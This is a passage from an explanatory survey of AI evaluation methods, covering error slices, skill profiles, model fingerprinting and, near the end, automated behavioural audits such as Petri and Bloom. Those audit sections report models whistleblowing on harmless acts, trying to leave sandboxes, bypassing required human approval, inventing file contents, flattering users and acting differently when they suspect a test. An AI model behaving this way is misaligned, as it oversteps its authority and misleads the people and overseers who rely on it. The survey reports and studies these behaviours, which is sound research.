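The researchers then searched the dataset for up to 40 photos that matched each hypothesis. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on these photos was at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy on that object. For 136 of the hypotheses, they found at least 15 matching photos, which they considered enough for a check.

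| Source of the photos | Photos matching the description (of 20) | Correct hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 8.8 | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 12.8 | 49% |
| Domino | 12.9 | 73% |

The students matched significantly more photos with either algorithm than with the random errors. For the share of correct hypotheses, only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. About a quarter of the hypotheses based on Domino's slices were still wrong, as were half of those based on PlaneSpot's. The checks were also imprecise, since with 40 photos and an accuracy of 70%, the margin of error is about 14 points either way. Some hypotheses near the 20-point threshold may therefore have been misjudged.

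The students also disagreed with one another. All three agreed on only 25% of the slices from the two algorithms, and for another 30%, each student described a different group. On one slice where they agreed, all three wrote that the model did badly on broccoli on pizza.

### A slice can show only part of a concept

Johnson and colleagues found that hypotheses were no more reliable when they fit more of the photos in a slice. When at least 15 of the 20 photos matched, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, about the same as the 61% for all hypotheses from the two algorithms.

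They suggest this happens because the algorithms look for errors. Suppose a test set contains 200 photos of stop signs in snow and the model misses 20 of them, the same 10% error rate as in any other weather. An algorithm might return a slice containing 18 of the missed signs and two that the model recognised. Every photo in the slice shows snow and the model's accuracy on them is 10%, so a person would naturally conclude that it fails in snow, even though its accuracy on all 200 snowy photos is 90%. A company that acted on the slice might pay for more snowy photos and gain nothing.

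The slice meets the formal definition of an error slice, but its slicing function selects only 20 photos, while one for "stop signs in snow" would select all 200. This is the *completeness* problem, in which the discovered slice is an unrepresentative part of the concept it seems to show. To check the conclusion, a tester has to measure performance on all available cases that fit the description, including those the model got right.

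### Searching for every case that fits a description

Yang and colleagues address the completeness problem with SemSlicer, which starts from the description, an approach they call *semantic slicing*. The user names a concept, and a language model answers a yes-or-no question about every text in the dataset, such as "Is the text related to Muslim?" A keyword search for "muslim" or "islam" would miss a comment about people with religious ties to Saudi Arabia, but the language model can include it.

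In the most accurate automatic version, GPT-4 Turbo labels eight examples, and a smaller model, Flan-T5-XXL, uses them as a guide for labelling the rest. Labelling a dataset of 6,000 comments for one slice cost about $1.70, compared with an estimated $432 for paying people to do the same work.

SemSlicer's average F1 score was 71.6% on 26 slices that already had labels. F1 is high only if most of the selected texts belong to the slice and most of the slice's texts are selected. The score rose to 75.9% when a person helped write the question. The automatic version found all seven slices on which the tested models did significantly worse than average, with one false alarm. Each of the 26 comparisons used the 5% significance level, so about one of the original seven could also be due to chance.

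Some of SemSlicer's apparent mistakes were disagreements about the concept. The researchers looked at 40 comments that SemSlicer had included but the existing labels had excluded, and judged that 24 of them belonged, such as one that mentioned scripture without using the word "Christian". In a small case study, a researcher asked for texts about gender, got many that merely contained words like "she", and then realised that the slice of interest was texts about power imbalances. Defining a slice in words can therefore take several attempts, and the measured accuracy will depend on which definition the tester settles on.

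SemSlicer tests weaknesses that the user already suspects, so it works best alongside a method for discovering them. Zhang and colleagues, at Apple, combine discovery and testing for models that locate objects in images. A language model proposes possible weaknesses, such as "bicycle at night", based partly on general knowledge and partly on descriptions of the dataset. A second model then scores how well each object fits the proposal, from 0 to 1. The method keeps a proposal only if errors become more common as the score rises. These scores provide more information than a yes-or-no slice, and a handful of selected errors is less likely to mislead the tester because the check includes objects that the detector identified correctly.

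The method's top ten results had a precision of 0.73 on a new benchmark, compared with 0.63 for the best alternative. To build the benchmark, three experts defined 42 weaknesses, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to them. The researchers then replaced all the other predictions with correct ones. As a result, every remaining error belongs to a known weakness, but the benchmark lacks the unsystematic errors that make weak subgroups hard to find in practice.

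An accurate description can also give the wrong reason for the errors. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) point out in *CB-SLICE* that methods like Domino get their descriptions from an outside model, which has no information about how the tested model reached its answer. *CB-SLICE* instead uses *concept bottleneck models*, which first predict concepts, such as "asymmetry" in a photo of a skin lesion, and then make a diagnosis from those predictions alone. It groups errors that come from mispredicting the same concepts. This bases the explanation on the model's own computation, but developers have to build the model this way from the start, and general-purpose language models don't have such a list of concepts.

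People can also help with the search. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) tests algorithms that choose a limited number of examples for a person to assign to slices, then use the answers to find the rest of each slice. It applies them to recognising toxic comments.

### Grouping test questions by skill

For general-purpose language models, a useful subgroup is often a set of questions that require the same skill. For example, a question about a ladder and a question about a ship may both require trigonometry, but grouping questions by subject would separate them.

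In *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models*, Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o solve 46,000 questions from 12 benchmarks step by step and name the skill it used at each step. This gave 278 skills with at least 100 questions each. Human reviewers judged about 96% of a sample of the skill labels to be relevant. The overall scores of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed by only 0.4%, but Gemini was 18% more accurate than the other two on calculating molar mass and 19% less accurate on applying constitutional law.

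These are the extremes of a long list, and with 100 questions a model's accuracy can be off by about 10 points either way, so a few large gaps would probably appear by chance. To test whether the differences were real, the researchers sent each question to the model with the best record on the relevant skills, as measured on the other questions only. This raised accuracy by up to 3.2% over using a single model. The skill scores therefore do help identify which model is better at some skills, but the gain is much smaller than the largest gaps suggest.

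Choosing the size of the groups is another difficulty. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) arranges skills in a tree, with broad ones such as algebra near the top and narrower ones below. At each point in the tree, a program tests whether the model's accuracy is significantly below a chosen threshold. It reports a broad skill as a weakness only if all its sufficiently large branches are weak too, so a model that fails at abstract algebra but can add and multiply isn't labelled "bad at algebra". On MATH, a set of competition problems, GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% on counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% on using trigonometry in geometry. Zeng and colleagues say they don't correct for the number of tests, so some reported weaknesses may be false alarms.

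They also found a subgroup where a model scored poorly because of how performance was measured. In Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, GPT-4 ranked well below much weaker models on a group of requests about ethical and sensitive communication. Many of these requests were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused.

A model can score low on a skill it has, because most questions require several skills and the failure may come from another one. *STaD* (2026) splits questions into steps and helps the model with selected steps. It reports that models can have a skill and still fail when they have to combine it with others. Slicing the inputs by single skills would not reveal which combination caused the failure.

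The largest study of this kind is by Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SkillEval*, who used the results of 3,811 language models on 9,523 questions. GPT-4o mini listed the skills each question needs, and a clustering algorithm merged more than 13,000 different names into 100 skills. The researchers then applied an existing method, which Wang and colleagues published in 2020. It extends the standard ability formula by giving each model a separate ability *θ*ₖ for each skill *k*, and each question a separate difficulty *b*ₖ:

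P(success) = σ(*F*(*a*(*θ*₁ − *b*₁)*q*₁, …, *a*(*θ*₁₀₀ − *b*₁₀₀)*q*₁₀₀))

Here *q*ₖ is 1 if the question needs skill *k* and 0 otherwise, so each *q*ₖ is a slicing function. *F* is a small network that combines the skills so that more ability never lowers the chance of success. This gives each model a profile of 100 abilities.

Three annotators checked a sample of 780 skill-question pairs, and a majority accepted 83.6% of them. The estimated abilities correlated at 0.73 with the models' actual accuracy by skill on questions left out of training. But 36% of the skills had fewer than ten questions, far too few to measure any of those skills precisely.

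Arda and colleagues also trained the system five times from different random starts. The abilities for each named skill had an average correlation of 0.96 between runs, compared with about zero for an earlier method that learns its own unnamed dimensions. The earlier method predicted answers to new questions slightly more accurately.

Sparse autoencoders with different random starts often learn different features. These skill profiles avoid that problem mainly because the researchers fixed the list of skills before training. Every run used the same 100 skills, a number they picked from seven options between 50 and 500. Agreement between runs therefore doesn't show that another language model, or another number of clusters, would divide the same questions into the same skills.

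## Describing a model by the pattern of its responses

An *input-output profile* records how often a model gives each response to each prompt in a fixed set. The tester sends every prompt many times and doesn't mark the responses right or wrong. The profile can therefore include requests such as "name a colour", which have no correct answer and so can't count towards an accuracy score for a whole test or a single skill. In the six-part form of a behavioural claim, the result is this distribution of responses instead of a single number.

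### Measuring the distance between two profiles

Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, defines a profile for one-word answers. A *cell* is one task in one language, such as asking in Russian for a random number from 1 to 100. The tester puts the question to model *M* many times and calculates the share of each answer, which gives a distribution *p̂*. With *k* cells, the profile is the list

*F*(*M*) = (*p̂*₁, *p̂*₂, …, *p̂*ₖ)

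To compare two models, Bruckner calculates the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* (JSD) between their answers in each cell and takes the average. For two distributions *P* and *Q*,

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = *H*((*P* + *Q*)/2) − (*H*(*P*) + *H*(*Q*))/2

Here *H* is the *entropy*, a measure of how varied the answers are. It is 0 if a model always gives the same answer and 1 if it divides its answers evenly between two options. The JSD is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answers in common.

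Suppose two toy models respond to three prompts as follows:

| Prompt | Model A | Model B | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | Heads 100% | Heads 50%, tails 50% | 0.31 |
| Name a colour | Blue 100% | Blue 100% | 0 |
| Pick a number from 1 to 10 | 7 100% | 3 100% | 1 |

For the coin, the average of the two distributions is 75% heads and 25% tails, which has an entropy of 0.81. Model A's entropy is 0 and model B's is 1, so the JSD is 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31. The distance between the profiles is (0.31 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.44.

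Two batches of answers from the same model differ by chance, so a distance between models is hard to interpret without knowing the distance between such batches. In Bruckner's data, the median distance was 0.140 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.463 between different models.

Counting identical answers doesn't work for long responses, because a model rarely writes the same essay twice. *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models* (2025) describes an alternative. A separate network turns each response into an embedding, and the tester averages the embeddings for each prompt. If *μ*_A and *μ*_B are the tables of averages for two models over *m* prompts, the distance between the models is

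‖*μ*_A − *μ*_B‖ / √*m*

*Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space* (2024) points out that averaging loses information. For example, a model that strongly supports a policy in half its answers and strongly opposes it in the other half could have nearly the same average as a model that is always neutral. The choice of prompts also matters, because two models that differ only on medical questions will look the same if every prompt is about cooking.

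These methods need both models to answer the same prompts. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) removes this requirement by also embedding the prompts, which lets it compare responses to similar prompts. It uses the resulting distances to estimate benchmark scores from saved responses.

### Fingerprints and descriptions

People use profiles for two purposes that are easy to confuse. A *fingerprint* identifies a model or reveals that it has changed, and any stable quirk can serve as one. A *descriptive profile* should help someone predict how the model will respond to new inputs. If a model nearly always picks 47 as its random number, that may help identify it, but it doesn't help a hospital judge whether the model's medical advice is safe.

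*Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), also distinguishes fingerprints from *watermarks*. A watermark is a signal that someone deliberately adds to a model or its output, whereas a fingerprint uses characteristics that the model already has.

### Identifying a model by its random numbers

Many people use models through resellers and can't see which weights are running. A provider could save money by secretly substituting a smaller or more compressed model. Bruckner cites an audit by Irena Gao and colleagues, who found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave outputs that did not match those of the original weights.

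Bruckner's fingerprint relies on language models being bad at making random choices. It uses ten tasks, such as flipping a coin or naming a random animal, each in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, for 40 combinations of task and language. In July 2026, Bruckner ran them on 165 models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. Each model answered most prompts 30 times, or 15 if it was expensive. The study collected 326,047 responses and cost $34.44.

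When asked in English for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. The most common answer was 47 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 53 for Llama 3.3. In the median cell, the most common answer made up 71% of the responses.

Bruckner tested whether these habits can confirm a model's identity by splitting each model's answers in half and checking whether pairs of halves came from the same model. At the threshold where both kinds of mistake were equally common, the test rejected 7.3% of genuine matches and accepted 7.3% of false ones. With only eight cells, the error rate was 10.6%.

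Even an error rate of 7.3% is too high for a positive result to count as proof. Suppose 50 of 1,000 services secretly run a different model. The test would catch about 46 of them but would also wrongly flag about 69 of the other 950. The error rate would probably be higher in practice, because each genuine match in the experiment came from a single round of data collection. When Bruckner took the reference answers from a different provider, the chance that a genuine match was closer than a false one fell from 97% to 88%.

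The same model can behave differently at different providers for innocent reasons, such as approved compression or updated weights. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of providers offering the same model and found a median distance of 0.227. Ten of the pairs were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models.

Fingerprints also give some information about a model's origins. A model's nearest neighbour belonged to the same family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. Palmyra X5, which its vendor markets as its own model, was only 0.141 from an open Qwen model, about the distance between two halves of one model's answers. But a model Nvidia built from Llama 3.3 was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama, so further training can hide a model's ancestry.

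The method excludes models that always reason before answering, because their answers come from a different process. It therefore can't be used without changes on some of the most capable models.

### Finding the model that another was built from

A more detailed fingerprint measures how a model's answer probabilities change after small edits to a question. Zeng, Chen and Wu (2026), in *Beyond QA Matching*, used 971 questions with four options, A to D, and made 13 edits to each. The edits included adding a space, putting the option letters in brackets, and adding "Please answer carefully." For each edit and option, they calculated

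*r* = log(probability after the edit) − log(probability before)

If an edit raises the probability of B from 0.40 to 0.50, *r* is log(0.50/0.40), or about 0.22. If the probability of A falls from 0.40 to 0.30, its *r* is about −0.29. Each question gives 13 × 4 = 52 values of *r*.

To compare two models, the method selects the 25 questions on which both models' probabilities change most. It then measures whether they change in the same direction, using the cosine between the two lists of changes. A model adapted from another should react to the edits in much the same way as the original, even if its final answers differ.

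The researchers tested the method on 22 models with a publicly documented parent, including versions that developers had compressed or trained to follow instructions. The method ranked the correct parent first among 19 candidates in all 22 cases, while comparing only the models' chosen answers did so in 14. But the perfect result depended on the set-up. The method identified the correct parent in 19 cases when it used the 100 most responsive questions instead of 25, and in 18 to 20 cases when the researchers rearranged the answer options. The correct parent was always among the candidates, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when it is missing.

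This method also needs the probabilities of all four options, which many commercial services don't provide. Its results are even less useful as a description than favourite numbers, since few users care how an extra space affects the probability of option C.

### Detecting silent updates

A fingerprint for detecting updates should be as sensitive as possible, whereas one for tracing a model's origins should, as Liu and colleagues note, survive changes such as compression and further training. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) looks for *border inputs*, where a model is close to switching between answers. If a model is almost equally likely to say "yes" or "no", a tiny change in its weights can noticeably alter how often it says each. A question that it answers "yes" 99.9% of the time would probably not reveal the change. The method needs only the text of the answers and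 costs about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest text-only method.

Some services also reveal the probabilities of individual tokens, which makes frequent checks cheap. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks of 189 model services from ten providers over more than four months. The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 of the services. All but three affected models with openly published weights, which users might expect to stay the same. Two providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, replied that they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

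A detected change is a reason to repeat other tests, but it doesn't reveal whether the model has become better, worse or less safe.

### What models write about when nobody gives them a topic

Some profiles describe behaviour that people might care about, such as what models write about by default. Kwon and Zou (2026) studied this in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, using 36 prompts with no topic, such as "Actually," and "Let's break this down." They also removed the *chat template*, the formatting that marks a text as a conversation with a user. With the template, models often just asked what the user wanted to discuss.

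The researchers collected 16,000 texts from each of 16 open models and had GPT-OSS-120B label their topics. Programming and mathematics made up 51.7% of the output of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models. Llama models wrote more about literature, psychology and philosophy, and Qwen models often produced multiple-choice exam questions. Religion accounted for 4.6% of DeepSeek's texts but less than 0.05% of GPT-OSS's.

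GPT-OSS-120B, which labelled the texts by topic, was also one of the tested models, so Kwon and Zou had two other models relabel an eighth of the texts. All three chose the same topic for only 63% of them, but the main differences between model families remained. The prompts affected the results more systematically. Openings such as "This article presents" led to more text about medicine and biology, so a model's "default" topics depend partly on how the tester starts the text.

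These profiles identify models moderately well. From a single text, a classifier identified the right family 80.4% of the time and the exact model 49.6% of the time. The study also found a privacy risk that an ordinary test could easily miss. Models sometimes got stuck repeating a phrase, and in one such text, a Llama model repeated working links to someone's personal Facebook and Instagram accounts.

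But the topics a model writes about most often are a poor guide to how well it can handle a topic that a user chooses. GPT-OSS models wrote about law in less than 0.2% of their texts, yet Kwon and Zou note that these models are not necessarily worse than the others on legal tests.

### Profiles of style and personality

In *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2025) tried to describe models more broadly. They gave 18 models 21 prompts about reasoning, personality, bias and sensitivity to wording, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored the responses. One prompt asked for help with a drone flight over a flat Earth, to test for *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong.

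The larger models scored similarly on abstract reasoning, but their scores for resisting sycophancy ranged from 0.25 for Grok-4 to 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.1 and Llama 3.1 405B. A user might want to know this about a model, unlike its favourite number. But 21 prompts across four areas are too few to measure a trait precisely, and Claude Opus 4.1 graded its own answers as well as its competitors'.

The researchers also assigned each model a personality type from Myers–Briggs, a popular questionnaire for people. Sixteen of the 18 models were typed as either "Inspector" or "Executive", so the label barely distinguishes them. Pei and colleagues think such default styles matter for predicting behaviour in new situations, but they didn't test whether their profiles predict it.

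*Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (2026) builds personality profiles from models' ratings of themselves on 464 traits. It cautions that these ratings depend on wording, context and settings, and may not match what an outside observer would find.

### Ability scales that predict results on new questions

The best evidence that a profile can predict behaviour comes from Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*. They place questions and models on the same 18 scales. Most measure general abilities, such as logical reasoning, or areas of knowledge, such as natural science. The other two measure how unusual and how long a task is.

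The method has three main steps:

1. **Rate the questions.** GPT-4o follows a written guide to rate how much each question demands on each scale, from 0 to 5 or more. The researchers rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample.
2. **Test the model.** For each level of one scale, the researchers select questions whose other demands are no higher than that level, and measure how many the model gets right.
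3. **Estimate the ability.** They fit an S-shaped curve to these results. The model's ability is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success.

For example, a DeepSeek model with 14 billion weights had abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. Typical questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, demand levels of 2 and 1 respectively, and the model got 90.5% of that test right. Typical questions in OlymMATH Hard, a set of olympiad problems, demand levels of about 4 or 5, and the model scored 13.3%. Someone who saw only one of these scores could easily conclude that the model was very good or very bad at mathematical reasoning.

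The skill profiles in *SkillEval* come from fitting thousands of models together, whereas this method estimates each model's abilities only from its own results. Adding other models therefore doesn't change the estimates. Estimates of high abilities are less certain because the battery has few questions at level 5 or above. To fit the curve, the researchers assume that every model's success rate falls to zero by level 20.

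Zhou and colleagues then tested whether the ratings could predict success on new questions. For each of 15 models, they used some of the questions to train a *random forest*, a standard statistical predictor, to predict whether the model answered correctly, based on each question's ratings and how hard its answer was to guess. They compared it with two predictors that used the question's text: a language model trained for the task, and another random forest that used simple word embeddings.

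They measured the predictor's accuracy by *AUROC*, the chance that it gives a higher probability of success to a question the model gets right than to one the model gets wrong. Guessing scores 0.5. The table averages the scores over the 15 models, giving more weight to the more accurate ones.

| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Trained language model | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
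| Questions from new tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

The ratings were no more accurate than the trained language model on familiar tasks, but they were more accurate on unfamiliar ones, which matter more to someone deciding whether to use a model for a new purpose. On average, the predicted probabilities differed from the actual success rates by only about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 points on new benchmarks. They are therefore more useful for estimating how many of 1,000 questions a model will get right than for deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

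Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, gives an accuracy of about 88% on new tasks. That figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, which isn't the percentage of correct predictions.

The method struggles with the most accurate models, according to results for individual models in an earlier version of the paper (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025). On new benchmarks, the AUROC for GPT-4o fell only from 0.88 to 0.83, but for o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, it fell from 0.85 to 0.71. The researchers attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard questions. Newer models are much more capable than o1, so predicting their failures would need harder questions and higher levels on the scales.

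The random forest made these predictions from the ratings of the questions, without using the 18 ability scores. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the rating system than for the profiles. The scales measure abilities, not propensities, so they can't predict whether a model will agree to help with a harmful request. Zhou and colleagues suggest that others could add scales for propensities.

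### Settings, versions and dates

A profile describes a model under particular settings. One of the most important is the *temperature*, which controls how random the model's choices are. At temperature *T*, an answer with probability *p* at the standard setting of 1 has a new probability proportional to

*p*^(1/*T*)

If a model answers "heads" 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, it will answer "heads" about 69% of the time at 0.5, and close to 100% of the time as the temperature approaches 0. Two testers using different temperatures could therefore get very different profiles from the same weights. Even a temperature of 0 doesn't guarantee identical answers. In Bruckner's study, 90.4% of cells gave the same answer every time at a single provider, but only 84.5% did when several providers' answers were combined.

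The text around the prompt also affects the responses. When Kwon and Zou asked models for a metaphor about time with the chat template present, most described a river or a weaver. Without the template, they also described mirrors, architects and currencies. Bruckner used only one system prompt, requiring one-word answers, so the study can't show how other system prompts would affect the fingerprints. It also treats each of its four languages as a separate cell and doesn't measure whether a model answers similarly across them. A profile based only on English prompts is weak evidence about a model's behaviour in Arabic.

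A profile should also identify the exact version of the model. Bruckner distinguishes a *checkpoint*, one fixed set of weights, from an *endpoint*, one provider's service for reaching it. Some names refer to a dated snapshot, but others are *rolling aliases*, often ending in "latest", which the provider can redirect to new weights at any time. The version of a downloaded model can also be unclear. Zeng, Chen and Wu did not record the revision codes of the files they downloaded, so they can't confirm exactly which versions they tested.

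A usable record of a profile should include:

- the checkpoint or file revision, the provider and the endpoint
- the first and last dates of data collection
- every prompt in full, including the system prompt, chat template and language
- the temperature, other sampling settings and number of responses per prompt
- the version of any model that labelled or scored the responses.

A tester can also store a cheap fingerprint with a detailed profile and retake the fingerprint regularly. Bruckner estimates that a check with 16 cells takes 240 one-word answers and costs at most a few cents. If the fingerprint changes, the tester knows to repeat the more expensive tests.

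An unchanged fingerprint is less informative than a changed one. Bruckner leaves out refusals so that changes to safety filters won't affect the result. A provider could therefore weaken a model's safeguards without changing which numbers, colours and animals the model names most often.

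## Audits of behaviour run by other AI models

Test suites, slices and profiles all use prompts that the tester chooses in advance. This works for single questions, but many people now use language models as *agents*, which carry out a task in many steps with tools such as a file system or an email account. What an agent does at step 30 depends on what it read and did in the previous 29. If the tester writes the whole conversation beforehand, the second message may make no sense after the model's first reply. Writing a script for every possible path is impractical, because a conversation that could go three ways at each of ten turns would need 3¹⁰ = 59,049 scripts.

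A person testing a model by hand would have to play the user, invent a company with its emails and files, and read the transcript. In an *automated behavioural audit*, like the one Anthropic ran on Fable 5.1, other AI models do most of this work. An *auditor* probes the model being tested, called the *target*, and a *judge* scores the transcript.

### One scenario from seed to score

Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for such audits, in October 2025. The name stands for Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions. This example adapts one of Anthropic's own tests, with some invented details and scores:

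1. **Seed.** A researcher writes a short instruction in ordinary language: make the target an office assistant at a company that pumps clean water into the sea, give it a routine task, and bury a memo about the water among its files.
2. **Set-up.** The auditor makes a plan and writes a system prompt that tells the target to act on its own initiative. It also creates tools for reading files and sending email. Then, as the user, it asks for a summary of the files for tomorrow's meeting.
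3. **Interaction.** The target asks to open a file, and the auditor makes up the contents. After reading the memo, the target tries to email an environmental regulator. The email goes nowhere, because the auditor simulates that tool as well.
4. **Rewind.** The auditor returns to the point before the memo and tries a version in which the company's director approved the pumping. The target has no record of the first attempt.
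5. **Score.** The judge reads the full transcript and gives it 8 for whistleblowing and 1 for deceiving the user, on a scale from 1 to 10.
6. **Human review.** A researcher sorts the transcripts by score and reads the most worrying ones. If the target had only emailed its own manager, the researcher might decide that 8 was too high.

In Petri, the target sees only the system prompt, the user's messages and the tool results, according to *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026). The auditor can also *prefill* the target's side of the conversation, writing words as if the target had already said them. Petri runs many seeds at once, so a researcher can test a new idea with a few minutes of hands-on work.

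### Reporting a company for dumping clean water

For the launch, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models. The seeds covered behaviours such as deception, sycophancy and attempts to avoid being shut down. One score, from 0 to 1, measured *misaligned behaviour*, a broad category for conduct that a model's developers or users would not want. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 scored about 0.15, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 0.4. Anthropic called the results "very provisional", because 111 scenarios leave out many unusual situations. Sonnet 4.5 also tended to speculate about whether it was being tested, which makes its low score harder to interpret.

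In the whistleblowing scenarios, some models tried to report a company for dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in sweets, although these acts were explicitly described as harmless. In fiction, an employee who finds hidden evidence of wrongdoing usually exposes it, and Anthropic suggests that the models may follow such story patterns more than any consistent aim of preventing harm.

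To find out which cues mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time and retested seven models. Removing the target's freedom to act on its own generally lowered whistleblowing scores the most. GPT-5's score, for example, fell from about 0.25 to under 0.05. Removing the company's wrongdoing, or its leaders' involvement, had smaller and more varied effects.

The smallest drop came from removing what the researchers call "Chekhov's gun", after the rule that a conspicuous detail in a story must matter later. This weakens the explanation a little, since one would expect such an obvious storytelling device to have a larger effect. The clean-water cases still show that a model can score high on whistleblowing without judging harm well. The score also comes from scenes that another model arranged around a secret, so it is poor evidence of how often the target would report a real employer.

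### Making the scenarios more realistic

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), released that January, added 70 seeds on subjects such as collusion between AI agents, for a total of 181. It also included changes meant to remove signs that the target was being tested, since a model that detects them may behave differently.

Some of these signs are unavoidable because they are part of the scenario. To test whether a model would misuse confidential files, for example, the auditor has to give it access to some. Others are avoidable, such as a user who behaves implausibly or a tool that gives inconsistent results. Anthropic rewrote many seeds with more background detail so that the auditor had less to make up. It also added a *realism classifier*, a model that checks each of the auditor's moves and prompts the auditor to rewrite any that seem implausible.

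On Claude models, the rewritten seeds alone led to a median reduction of 21.7% in the rate at which targets mentioned being tested. The classifier alone reduced the rate by 37.2%, and the two together reduced it by 47.3%. These reductions are relative, so using both would lower a rate of 30% to about 16%. The rates cover only what targets wrote, and Anthropic had no firm evidence about unstated suspicions.

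Several models took fewer drastic actions that nobody had asked for when the scenarios were rewritten to be more realistic. The researchers read the transcripts and found that some models never noticed the *honeypot*, a tempting opportunity to misbehave, which the rewritten scenarios often placed later in the conversation and among ordinary material. This was a likelier explanation for the drop than better behaviour. A low score can therefore mean that the model resisted the temptation or that it missed it, and someone may have to read the transcript to find out which.

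Anthropic later gave Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, so that people would see Petri's results as independent of any AI company. Clauday's *Anthropic Hands Petri to Meridian Labs* dates the transfer to 7 May 2026. Anthropic reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had already made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research.

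The third version of Petri, released with the transfer, has an add-on called Dish that runs the target inside the software people actually use it with. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* explains that this software supplies the real system prompt and tools, so the auditor only has to play the user. This leaves fewer invented details for the target to notice.

### Measuring one behaviour with Bloom

Petri scores a few transcripts per seed on many kinds of behaviour, which makes it good for finding problems but less good for measuring how common one of them is. Anthropic built a second tool, Bloom, for that purpose. The researcher describes a single behaviour, and Bloom works in four stages:

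1. One model studies the description and any example transcripts, and works out what to measure.
2. Another invents scenarios that might bring the behaviour out.
3. An auditor runs the scenarios on the target, playing the user and the tools.
4. A judge scores each transcript from 0 to 10 for the presence of the behaviour.

The main result is the *elicitation rate*, the share of transcripts that score at least 7. Anthropic measured it for four behaviours in 16 models, using 100 transcripts per behaviour and repeating each test three times. Kimi K2 Thinking encouraged users' delusions in only 2% of transcripts, but its rates for the other three behaviours were between 42% and 74%, a difference that an average over all four would have hidden.

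To check that Bloom can tell models apart, the researchers used system prompts to give Claude models ten quirks, such as flattery, and compared them with the ordinary versions. Bloom distinguished the altered model from the ordinary one in nine cases. In the tenth, self-promotion, people read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often. This is good evidence that Bloom detects strong tendencies, but a model instructed to flatter people is probably easier to detect than one with a slight tendency to do so.

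Reading the transcripts also helped to explain a result about *self-preferential bias*, a model's tendency to favour itself when choosing between options. Claude Sonnet 4 showed less of this bias when it reasoned for longer, mainly because it more often noticed the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option. It didn't become much more even-handed between itself and other models.

### The audit of Claude Mythos 5.1

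Anthropic runs a larger audit of the same kind before it releases a model. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the April 2026 version, describes 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 scenarios and scored on roughly 30 dimensions. By September, when Anthropic published the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the audit had grown to about 4,100 sessions per model, about 2,100 scenarios and several dozen dimensions. People wrote most of the scenarios.

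The auditor can also give the target real tools in a *sandbox*, a computer isolated from other systems, and can continue real sessions in which an earlier model behaved recklessly. The auditors were Claude Mythos 5 and a version of it without safeguards. Mythos 5 was also the judge.

The judge scores nearly every transcript on every dimension, so a conversation about personal finance also gets a score for harmful sexual content. Average scores are therefore low on many dimensions and hard to interpret alone. Anthropic considers them useful mainly for comparing models. The table compares Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5 and with Claude Opus 5, which had the best overall results of any Claude model when Anthropic released it in July.

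| Behaviour | Mythos 5.1 against Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 against Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned behaviour overall | Slightly worse | Better |
| Accepting claims of permission that it can't verify | Worse | Similar |
| Bypassing a required human approval | Slightly worse | Better |
| Trying to get out of its sandbox | Similar | Better |
| Ignoring explicit constraints | Better | Better |
| Inventing the contents of files or messages | Better | Better |

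The separate scores are more useful than the overall one to someone choosing between these models. A company that uses an agent to delete old data may care most about whether the agent waits for approval, and Opus 5 did slightly better at that. Mythos 5.1 would be the better choice for a task where the main danger is a report based on files that don't exist.

Anthropic released the successors, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, in November 2026. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists a new part of the audit that tests whether a model will publish harmful content to package registries, which are public collections of shared code that programmers download.

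### Seven blind spots

Section 6.4.1 of the 5.1 card lists seven areas that the audit covers poorly:

- **Realism:** simulated scenarios may not unfold as real ones would.
- **Sandboxes:** flaws in the imitation of a real computer system can reveal the test.
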